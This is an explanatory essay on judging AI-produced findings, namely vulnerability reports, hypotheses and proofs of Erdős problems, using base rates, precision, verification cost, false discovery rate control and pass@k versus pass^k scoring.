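# Telling lucky hits from competence in AI-discovered vulnerabilities, hypotheses and theorems

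## What counts as a finding, and three ways luck can produce one

Language models now search source code for security flaws, suggest scientific hypotheses and write proofs of open conjectures. They produce many candidates, and some turn out to be right. It is harder to say how much credit a model deserves for these, because any system that makes enough guesses, or tries enough easy problems, will sometimes be right. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes that people announcing such successes usually leave out the failures, the number of attempts, the computing power, the amount of human help, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

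### Two systems with ten hits each

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, search the same program for security flaws. The program has 8,000 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and 40 of them contain a serious flaw. Each system finds ten of the 40, but A reports 12 functions in total and B reports 2,000.

A *candidate* is anything a system puts forward as a possible finding, before anyone has checked it. A *hit* is a candidate that checking has confirmed as true. Both systems have ten hits, and someone who knew only that would rate them equal. Telling them apart requires the *denominator*, which is the total number of targets tried, attempts made or candidates produced. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the AI solutions to open mathematical problems that companies and users have announced as "a numerator without a denominator".

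*Precision* is the share of reported candidates that are true, which is 83% for System A and 0.5% for System B. *Recall* is the share of all available true findings that the system reports, which is 25% for both, since each found ten of the 40 flaws. In real software nobody knows the total number of flaws, so people can usually measure recall only where they planted or catalogued the flaws beforehand.

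The *verifier* decides which candidates to accept, and can be a person, a program, a proof checker, a laboratory test or another model. The *verification cost* is the money, compute or expert time needed to settle whether a candidate is true, new and relevant. If an engineer needs an hour per candidate, finding the ten flaws among System A's candidates takes 12 hours, and finding System B's takes 2,000 hours, about a working year. If an automatic test needs one second per candidate, checking all of System B's candidates takes 33 minutes, and the difference between the systems hardly matters.

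Now suppose that System A began with the same 2,000 candidates as System B, and that a built-in filter discarded 1,988 of them before anyone looked. The *base rate*, meaning the share of candidates that are true before any filtering, is then 0.5% for both systems. System A is no better at coming up with candidates, but it has a good verifier and System B has none. The right denominator for System A is therefore 12 for an engineer who reads the reports and 2,000 for a researcher who studies how the system generates ideas.

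Low base rates also make accuracy a poor measure of a verifier. A filter that rejected all 2,000 candidates would be right 99.5% of the time but find nothing. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, raise this problem and instead measure the share of true candidates that a verifier rejects (its *false rejection rate*) separately from the share of false candidates that it rejects (its *true rejection rate*).

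### How each field settles a candidate

An engineer checks a reported software vulnerability by reproducing it and then judging whether it matters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps a public tally of the flaws Claude has found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before any sorting. Outside security firms try to reproduce a candidate, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write a report for the software's maintainers. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them.

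That figure is the precision over only the candidates that the firms reviewed, out of 37,966 that Claude had produced. It also counts real bugs as true even if somebody had already reported them or the maintainers are unlikely to fix them, for instance because normal use never reaches the faulty code. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic gave results for 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed 90.6% of them as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

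Researchers judge a hypothesis by experiment or by comparing it with existing data. In an interview with Tao, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast used the astronomer Johannes Kepler as the model case. Kepler tried one relationship after another between the planets' orbits, some involving musical notes or Platonic solids, and used Tycho Brahe's observations to find out which one held. The host thought that language models could work the same way wherever comparable data exist.

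Experiments are noisier than crashes, though. A test at the conventional 5% significance level lets through about one false hypothesis in twenty. If System B's 1,990 false candidates had been hypotheses, one round of such tests would have produced about 100 false confirmations and at most ten true ones. Even a hypothesis that passes may already be known, or concern an effect too small to be useful.

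For a theorem, the verifier is either an expert who reads the proof or a proof checker. Lean, the best-known example, is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In Adamczewski and Bloom's trial, the checker kept its own trusted copy of each conjecture and accepted a submission only if it proved or refuted exactly that statement from a short list of permitted axioms. An accepted submission is therefore a valid proof or refutation of the formal statement. But the checker cannot determine whether that statement matches what the mathematician who posed the problem meant, or whether someone solved the problem decades ago.

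Both gaps are large in practice. Bloom's website catalogues hundreds of open questions left by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind system on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of the answers. They found 63 mathematically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 correct answers rested on a misread convention or a faulty problem statement, which often made the task trivial. Of the 13, five contained a solution that appeared to be new. The precision is therefore 31.5% if a finding only has to be true, 6.5% if it must also address the intended problem, and 2.5% if it must also be new. The team's own experts judged that none of the five amounted to a research paper by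 itself, although one led to a paper after people and AI systems generalized it together.

A result that seems new can turn out to be old. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces Erdős Problem #397, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, to a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. But an old result can still be useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's site had not marked as solved. The solutions had already been published, but reporting them spares other mathematicians the effort of solving those problems again.

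Whether a true, new theorem is worth having is partly a matter of taste. Tao has a high standard: someone must also explain the proof clearly, and other mathematicians must absorb it into their own work. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even after a computer had verified it.

### Three kinds of luck

People can mean different things when they call a hit lucky, and a test that detects one kind of luck can miss another.

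The simplest kind of luck is a blind guess. One in 200 functions in the invented program has a flaw, so a script that picked 2,000 functions at random would find ten flaws on average, the same as System B. With 12 picks, it would find 0.06 on average, so guessing cannot explain System A's ten. This comparison uses a *guessing baseline*, which is the score a procedure with no relevant skill would get from the same number of attempts.

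Such baselines can match or beat a model. Researchers often let a model answer a question many times and count the question as solved if any answer is right. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected that part of the improvement from this method comes from test sets in which a few common answers recur, so in *Keep Guessing?* they compared repeated sampling with listing likely answers. Honovich and Levy, two of the team, report that on one set of mathematics problems and one set of factual questions, the list did as well as the model or better, with far fewer tries. Blind guessing is the greatest danger where a short answer, a yes or no, or a pointer to a line of code can count as a success. It is very unlikely to produce a working exploit or a twenty-page proof.

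A system can also have real skill but rarely succeed. It might find the right argument in one attempt out of a hundred, and an observer who sees only that attempt will expect too much of the next one. Repeated attempts can show how reliable the system is. After their main trial, Adamczewski and Bloom gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra further tries at the same Erdős problems. Counting all tries, it settled one conjecture in six out of six attempts, another in four out of four, a third in two out of four, and two more in one out of three each.

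If the attempts behind those records were independent and alike, six successes out of six would put the underlying success rate above about 54%, at 95% confidence, while one out of three would fit anything from about 1% to about 90%. These ranges are rough because the attempts varied in budget and set-up. The estimate should also leave out the success that drew attention to a problem, since nobody would have repeated the attempt without it. A proof that a system finds once in a hundred tries is still as valid as any other, and its low success rate affects only what to expect from the next attempt.

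Luck is harder to detect when the target was easy. A system can solve an easy problem every time, with a proof that no guesser could have written, and so pass both tests above. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao called current models "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". He has also warned, as The Decoder reported, that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by several orders of magnitude and that nobody ever seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem may therefore have stayed open for fifty years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

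The remedy is to fix the targets in advance and report the result for all of them. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on the site, based on their interest and apparent difficulty, before any model in the trial had tried them. Five models then each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

A fixed list stops anyone from choosing flattering targets afterwards, but the targets may still be easy. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that some of theirs may have surprisingly simple solutions. They also make clear that easy targets do not explain every AI success in mathematics. Mathematicians had written numerous papers on the unit distance conjecture before an AI system disproved it in May 2026.

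### What a score is for

An evaluator who has dealt with all three kinds of luck must still decide what the score should measure. People want it to measure at least three things: what a system can ever do, what it does reliably, and what its output is worth to someone who must check it.

To measure the limit of a system's ability, researchers allow many attempts at a task and require only one success. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats pass@k at large k as a sign of whether a system can produce a correct answer at all. This standard is generous because, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out, when k grows without limit the score becomes the share of tasks on which the system has any chance of success. A system that succeeds once in a million attempts at each task then gets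 the same score as one that always succeeds.

Measuring reliability instead requires the probability that all k attempts succeed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by running models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks and all 20 times on 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 47.53% of the tasks, more than four times Qwen's share, although its average on a single attempt was only moderately higher, at 66.50% against 51.70%.

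Neither count includes the work of the person who receives the output. More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer is right, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that they do not make the right answer easier to recognize. If the most common answer is wrong, selecting answers by frequency makes choosing the wrong one more likely as attempts increase. *NOVA* (2026) concludes that once checking takes much more effort than generating, the rate of new findings depends mainly on how much checking people can do. Anthropic likewise reports that human review is the slowest step in its vulnerability search. The useful figure for a reviewer is the number of candidates to read per hit, which is 1.2 for System A and 200 for System B.

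No single number can measure the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, the chance that every attempt succeeds, and the amount a reviewer has to read. Going from one attempt to 20 raises the first and lowers the second. If no automatic check exists, it also gives the reviewer 20 answers to read instead of one.

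## Base rates, precision and the cost of checking

How much a reviewer has to read per hit depends on how well a verifier sorts the candidates beforehand and on what share of them are true. People easily forget the second factor because it is a property of the candidates, and you can't learn it by testing the verifier alone.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidates, of which ten (a base rate of 1%) are true. A model reads them all first, and people check only those it passes. The model wrongly rejects 5% of the true candidates and correctly rejects 90% of the false ones. On average, it passes 9.5 of the ten true candidates and 99 of the 990 false ones, so people check 108.5 candidates to find 9.5 hits. The precision is 8.8%, and each hit takes 11.4 reviews.

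If the same model screens 1,000 candidates of which 100 are true, it passes 95 of the true ones and 90 of the 900 false ones. Precision rises to 51% and each hit takes only 1.9 reviews, although the model is no better than before.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Write p for the base rate, FNR for the false rejection rate and TNR for the true rejection rate (the letters stand for "false negative rate" and "true negative rate"). A candidate is true and passes with probability p(1 − FNR), and is false and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − TNR). Precision is the first of these as a share of the two together:

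precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)]

Turning the fraction upside down gives the number of candidates a person must review for each true one that the filter keeps, which is the form Nie and colleagues use:

reviews per hit = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p(1 − FNR)]

The 1 is the true candidate, and the rest is the number of false ones that pass the filter with it. When true candidates are rare, making them ten times rarer multiplies the number of false ones per hit by about ten. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same filter requires 106 reviews per hit.

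*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) points out that the calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a candidate is true after it passes a test equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the test passes a true candidate as a false one. For the filter above, the ratio is 95% to 10%, or 9.5. Passing the filter therefore turns odds of 1 to 99 into 9.5 to 99, and odds of 1 to 9 into 9.5 to 9.

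A proof checker almost never passes a false candidate, so its likelihood ratio is very high and the base rate hardly matters, but only for the claim it checks. In Feng and colleagues' run on the Erdős problems, even with a perfect test of correctness, people would still have had to read about 13 answers for each new one.

At the other extreme, a test can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) argues that this happens when people judge AI output by whether it looks convincing, since developers train generators to produce convincing output whether or not it is true. Its example is software that reconstructs what a person saw from a brain scan. Suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90% of spurious ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so with a base rate of 1%, precision is also about 1%. A harder test is to try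 to identify the right picture among 100 from the reconstruction. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, the ratio is 90, and precision rises to 48% at the same base rate.

### What a hit costs

Suppose each of the first 1,000 candidates cost $1 to generate and each human check costs $200. Checking everything costs $201,000 and finds all ten hits, at $20,100 each. Filtering first costs $22,700 and finds 9.5 hits on average, at about $2,400 each. These figures assume the filter is free, but filtering would still lower the cost per hit at $160 per candidate.

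The average cost doesn't show the tradeoff between saving money and missing hits, though. The filter saves $178,300 but loses half a hit, so it saves about $357,000 for each hit lost. That is worthwhile for minor bugs, but a company should check everything if one missed flaw could cost it millions.

Of the $2,400 spent per hit, about $105 pays for generating candidates and the rest pays for the time people spend checking them. Free generation would cut the cost per hit by 4%, while halving the cost of checking would cut it by 48%.

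*NOVA* derives the general result for a system that checks every candidate it generates. If generating a candidate costs g and checking it costs c, a budget B pays for B / (g + c) candidates. The expected number of new findings is that number times the share of candidates that are new, true and accepted. When c is much larger than g, the number of candidates is close to B / c, so cheaper generation adds few. For example, if each candidate costs $1 to generate and $200 to check, $201,000 pays for 1,000 candidates. Free generation would raise that to 1,005, and $100 checks would raise it to 1,990. No such general formula exists when a filter chooses which candidates people check, because the best split of the money then depends on how well the filter ranks them.

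Each new finding tends to cost more as a search goes on, because the system keeps rediscovering the easy ones. *NOVA* models this by assuming that the j-th most common finding turns up with frequency proportional to 1/j^α, where α is above 1. If the valid share of the output stays constant, the cost of generating D different findings grows as D^α. When α is 2, ten times as many findings cost a hundred times as much.

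The other reason is that new truths become rarer, so the verifier has to become stricter. If a verifier accepts 95% of true candidates and at least half of the newly accepted candidates must be true, it can accept at most about 1% of false ones when the base rate is 1%, and about 0.1% when the base rate is 0.1%. The filter in the example accepts 10% of false ones, which is far too many in either case. A verifier that worked well at the start of a search may be useless by the end, even though its error rates have stayed the same.

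### Moving the threshold

Most verifiers give each candidate a score, and someone has to set the threshold for accepting one. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Nie and colleagues point out that moving the threshold selects a point on the verifier's trade-off between the two but doesn't improve that trade-off.

In *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a random forest, a standard type of statistical classifier, to rank 41,127 compounds by how likely they were to be active against HIV. The US National Cancer Institute had already tested every compound and found 1,443 (3.5%) active, so recall is known exactly.

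| Compounds picked from the top | Active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 96.0% | 3.3% |
| 200 | 172 | 86.0% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 372 | 74.4% | 25.8% |
| 2,056 | 839 | 40.8% | 58.1% |

Every row describes the same classifier, so someone who wanted to impress could accurately quote either 96% precision or 58% recall. Only 30% of the last 1,556 picks were active, a much lower yield than the total suggests.

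Rejecting every compound would again score higher on accuracy. It classifies 96.5% of the pool correctly, compared with 95.6% for picking 2,056 compounds, of which 839 are active.

Comparing precision across pools with different base rates can mislead. In another of the data sets that Basu and Chakraborty used, which records drug side effects, 46.2% of the compounds were positive. Picking compounds there at random would give a precision of 46.2%, higher than the 40.8% in the last row of the table. Likelihood ratios allow a fairer comparison because they measure how much being picked raises the odds that a compound is positive. The classifier's 2,056 picks raised those odds about 19-fold, while random picking leaves them unchanged.

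That conversion requires the base rate, which is often unknown for AI discoveries. Without it, comparing the 94.2% for Anthropic's reviewed vulnerability candidates with the 31.5% for Feng and colleagues' gradable answers doesn't reveal which system was better at its job. Reviewers can still use the percentages to judge how much of their time each set of candidates would waste.

### The share of published findings that are true

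Scientists ran into the same problem long before language models. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, treated a statistical test as the verifier. Let R be the ratio of true to false relationships among those that a field tests, α the chance that the test passes a false one, and β the chance that it misses a true one. The share of positive findings that are true is then

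(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

This is the precision formula in different notation, where β is the false rejection rate and α is one minus the true rejection rate. A finding is more likely true than false only if (1 − β)R is greater than α.

In the essay's main example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and ten of the links are real. The test detects 60% of real links and passes 5% of false ones. It yields six true findings and about 5,000 false ones, so a positive result has a 0.12% chance of being true.

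Bias and repeated testing by different teams further reduce the chance that a positive result is true. Ioannidis defines bias as the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. If bias is 10%, the chance falls to 0.044%. If ten teams run the same test and any positive result becomes public, the formula gives about 0.025% (the essay prints 0.015%).

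More testing can raise or lower precision, depending on what counts as success. If ten teams test a claim and any one success is enough, a positive finding is less credible. But replication raises the share of findings that are true, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. In the gene example, each independent positive result multiplies the odds by 12, so if four teams all got one, a variant would go from one chance in 10,000 to about two in three.

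The claim in the essay's title depends on the numbers that go into the formula, which were disputed. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular. In their view, the model allows any single study to provide only modest evidence, so low credibility follows almost automatically. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formulas work with any significance threshold, and that the essay's own examples range from 0.1% credibility for mass searches to 85% for large, well-run trials. The two sides disagreed about how strong the evidence from a typical study is, which the formula cannot settle, but neither disputed Bayes' theorem.

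Ioannidis's model fits AI search even less well, because it assumes that the teams are independent and can be counted. Ten runs of one language model share the same training data and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten laboratories. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly argue that hits from a shared shortcut, or from answers leaked into the training data, are weaker evidence than the same number of independent hits.

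Uncounted attempts weaken the evidence even more. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustration, a false claim passes one analysis 2% of the time and a true one 90%, a likelihood ratio of 45. If somebody runs 20 independent analyses and reports only the best, a false claim passes 33% of the time and the ratio falls to about 3. At a base rate of 1%, the chance that the claim is true drops from 31% to about 3%, though the report looks the same in both cases.

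### Controlling the false discovery rate

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) notes that if every hypothesis is false and the tests are independent, 20 tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 100 tests have a chance above 99%. The traditional remedy is to make each test so strict that even one false positive across the whole set is unlikely, but stricter tests also miss many real effects.

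Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a looser target that suits searches better. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false, counted as zero when none are reported. Someone screening chemicals for possible drugs can tolerate a few false leads if they make up a small part of the list.

Their procedure uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. To hold the false discovery rate at 5% over m tests, a researcher

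1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the i-th one with 0.05 × i / m;
3. finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and reports it and all the smaller ones as discoveries.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied this to a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The strict method sets a limit of 0.05 / 15, or 0.0033, for every outcome, and three outcomes met it. The difference in deaths had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, and missed that limit. The new procedure sets a limit of 0.0133 for the fourth-smallest p-value, so it counts the difference in deaths as a discovery.

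The proof assumes that the researcher knows the full set of hypotheses in advance. Suppose the 15 outcomes had been the most striking of 150, and the other 135 had shown nothing. The limits would be ten times lower, and only two of the four discoveries would remain, not including the difference in deaths. An AI agent can try and discard hundreds of analyses in an afternoon, and unless a program logs them all, nobody knows m, the number of hypotheses tested. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* therefore describes software that enforces online versions of the procedure, which handle tests one by one as they arrive.

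The original proof also assumes independent tests. *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to one form of positive dependence, but the guarantee still covers only the average over many searches. Candidates from one model can all be wrong for the same reason, for example when 100 vulnerability reports rest on a single misreading of how a library works. A false discovery rate of 5% could then mean that most searches contain no errors and one in twenty contains almost only errors.

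Many AI candidates do not come with a p-value. A model's rating of a proof is not a p-value, although researchers could turn it into one by rating a large number of proofs known to be wrong and counting how many score at least as high. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) cites guidelines that call for about 10,000 reference samples per hypothesis when testing 1,000 hypotheses at a 5% false discovery rate. That makes ten million samples if the hypotheses cannot share them.

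### Charging for wrong answers

An evaluator can also discourage a system from submitting bad candidates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models encourage guessing, because a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

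"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c then expects c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points at 90%. The idea is old, and several national examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers.

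Such a rule separates Systems A and B, which had ten hits each. At a threshold of 50%, System A scores 8 for its 12 reports and System B scores −1,980 for its 2,000. At 90%, even System A scores −8, because its precision of 83% is below the threshold.

The right threshold depends on what checking costs. If a check costs $200 and a hit is worth $20,000, a candidate is worth submitting whenever its chance of being true is above 200 / 20,000, or 1%, so the penalty for a wrong answer should be about 0.01 points. The penalty should be zero when an automatic check is free and reliable, since the system may as well guess, and high when a specialist needs a week to check each proof. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real costs, since these vary with the task and the user. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that every model is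 given the rules.

### The Budget-Sensitive Discovery Score

Basu and Chakraborty try to build the costs into the score. Their Budget-Sensitive Discovery Score applies to a system that may pick at most a fixed number of candidates for testing:

score = recall − λ × (share of picks that are false) − γ × (share of the pool left undecided)

The weight λ penalizes false picks, and γ penalizes declining to judge a candidate. Averaging over several budgets gives a single figure, so no one can make a system look good by choosing a budget that suits it.

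In the worked example, ten of 100 candidates are true, and the penalty weights are λ = 1 for false picks and γ = 0.3 for undecided candidates. One system picks ten candidates, eight of them true, and scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Another picks ten, five of them true, and scores 0. A third picks five, all true, but leaves 50 undecided and scores 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. The first system wins here, but with the same picks the more cautious third system would beat it if someone judged false picks bad enough to set λ above 2.25.

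Basu and Chakraborty suggest setting λ by dividing the cost of a false pick by the value of a hit. For drug screening they suggest $5,000 and $50,000, which makes λ 0.1. Yet their main results on drug screening use a λ of 1, the value they derive for cancer biopsies. With λ at 1, the random forest's 2,056 picks from the HIV compounds score −0.01, slightly below the zero that a system would get for rejecting every compound, but with λ at 0.1 they score 0.52. At the suggested dollar values, those picks would cost about $10 million to test and yield hits worth about $42 million.

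The formula also has no single λ that works for every budget, because it divides hits by the number of true candidates in the pool but false picks by the number of picks. With 50 picks from the HIV compounds, an extra hit adds 1/1,443 to the score and a false pick subtracts λ/50. If λ is 1, one false pick outweighs 28 hits, and the forest's best 50 picks score −0.007 even though 48 of them are active. λ equals the ratio of cost to value only when the number of picks matches the number of true candidates, as it does for the first two systems in the worked example. Basu and Chakraborty proved 20 properties of the score in Lean, but those proofs don't show that it measures what its users care about.

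The weights can also change which system ranks first. With λ at 1, the forest's plain ranking came first with an average score of −0.046, ahead of a method that combined several rankings (−0.102) and all seven language models tested. The language models, which included ChatGPT-5.2, received each molecule as a line of text and had no tools. The best of them scored −0.126 with the forest's predictions to help it. With λ at 2 and γ at 0.5, however, the combined method scored −0.649 and the forest −0.670, and the gap was wider with λ at 5 and γ at 1, where they scored −2.270 and −2.540. These figures contradict Basu and Chakraborty's own statement that the forest kept first place at all four settings they tabulated.

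## What repeated attempts do to a score

The scores above count candidates. Most tests of language models count tasks instead, and many allow several attempts at each. They usually report pass@k. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a set of tasks is the average of this figure over the tasks. The formula fails if one attempt affects the next, for example when an agent reads the error messages from its first try before making a second. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that if later attempts rely on something outside the model, earlier ones must not change it.

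### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from recorded attempts. They could make k attempts and check whether any succeeds, but for a single task that gives only a yes or a no. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard alternative, which uses a larger number of attempts, n, of which c succeed. C(n, k) denotes the number of ways to choose k items from n.

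1. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n recorded attempts.
2. C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures.
3. The share of groups with at least one success is the estimate:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a system succeeds once in ten attempts and we want to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts from ten, and 126 of them leave out the success. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252, or 0.5, which matches the even chance that a random half of the attempts includes the one that worked.

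The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Chen and colleagues prove this with a binomial sum. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the estimate as an average over all groups of k attempts, which allows a shorter proof. Before the run, each group has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)^k.

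Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, for one success in ten attempts. Estimates made this way are too low on average. If the true success rate is 10%, the true pass@5 is 41.0%. Over many repetitions of the ten-attempt experiment, this method averages 34.9%, while the unbiased estimator averages 41.0%.

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off on a single task. In the same example, its standard deviation for one task is 33 percentage points, compared with 49 for making five attempts and recording a yes or a no. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the 33 points to about three. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making at least two to four times as many attempts as the k of interest.

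### How quickly scores rise

A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. A reader who sees only the pass@100 could easily think the system has nearly mastered the task.

Guessers gain from repetition too. If a task has m equally likely answers and a program picks one at random each time, its guessing baseline is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

With 100 possible answers and 100 attempts, that is 63%. A guesser that never repeats an answer does better, scoring k/m, which reaches 100% at the hundredth attempt. If some answers are more common than others, the best strategy is to list the most common ones first, as Yona and colleagues did.

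More attempts can therefore hide a difference in skill. With one attempt, the system with a 5% success rate scores five times as high as the random guesser with 100 possible answers. With 100 attempts, it scores only 1.6 times as high, and with 1,000, both score nearly 100%.

The estimator's formula also gives the baseline for a search that succeeds if it finds any flaw, which is the chance that random picks include at least one. In the invented program with 8,000 functions (n), 40 of them flawed (c), 100 different functions picked at random (k) have a 40% chance of including a flaw. With 2,000 picks, the number System B reported, the chance is above 99.99%.

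### Two systems whose ranking reverses

Two more hypothetical systems, H and F, take the same test. System H always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. System F solves each task in only 5% of its attempts.

With one attempt per task, H scores 50% and F scores 5%. H stays at 50% with more attempts, but F overtakes it at the 14th and reaches 99.4% at the 100th. Both rankings are correct, the first as a measure of what a user gets from a single request and the second as a measure of which tasks a long search can solve.

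A single average can't reveal which way the scores will go. Four systems could all succeed on 5% of attempts overall and still have very different scores at 100 attempts:

| Success rates across tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| Varied, with 17% of tasks below a 1% success rate | 5% | 34.5% | 84.0% |
| Very uneven, with 79% of tasks below a 1% success rate | 5% | 13.8% | 23.0% |
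| 100% on one task in 20 and 0% on the rest | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. For a given average, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard and lowest when the system solves each task either always or never. Extra attempts help most on tasks the system solves occasionally, and the average doesn't show how many of those there are.

### The beta-binomial model

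The two middle rows use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). The second row has α = 1 and β = 19, and the third has α = 0.05 and β = 0.95. Each task gets a success rate from this distribution, and the number of successes on that task then follows the ordinary binomial distribution. The combination is the beta-binomial model, for which

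pass@k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)]

In the second row, pass@k simplifies to k/(k + 19). Solving 90% of tasks then takes 171 attempts per task, and solving 99% takes 1,881, which is 11 times as many. If every task had a 5% success rate, the same improvement would take only twice as many attempts, 90 instead of 45. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern. On any one task, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially as attempts increase. The average of that chance over all tasks can fall much more slowly, as a power of k, because a few very hard tasks make up a growing share of the unsolved ones.

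The model is useful for predicting scores when k is too large to test. Chen and colleagues' estimator is undefined when k is larger than n, so someone with 50 attempts per task can't use it for pass@1,000. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) instead find the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely, then use those values in the model to predict the score.

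The more common method is to plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The curve may also become straight only at values of k beyond the data. In their tests, the straight line sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the tasks, and the beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate.

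They also divide the attempts unevenly among tasks, since an attempt on an easy task reveals little about pass@k at large k. They show that if the success rates were known, the best number of attempts for a task with success rate p would be proportional to √[p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)]. This peaks at p = 1/(2k), so for pass@100 the most informative tasks have a success rate of about 0.5%. The rates aren't known in advance, so their procedure gives the next attempt to whichever task has the fewest successes so far.

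Applying this model to open questions is a serious problem, though, because a beta distribution gives no task a success rate of exactly zero, so the model predicts that every task will eventually be solved. Some tasks are impossible, such as proving a false conjecture or exploiting a function that has no flaw. Even 100 failures in a row can't show whether a task is impossible or just hard. The success rate could be zero or as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), so the predicted pass@1,000 could be anything from 0% to practically 100%.

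### Three alternatives

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a task with success probability p per attempt, pass^k is p^k, and the unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Nine successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass^5 of 50%. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds. The two are equal for System H at any k, but 99.4 points apart for System F at 100 attempts.

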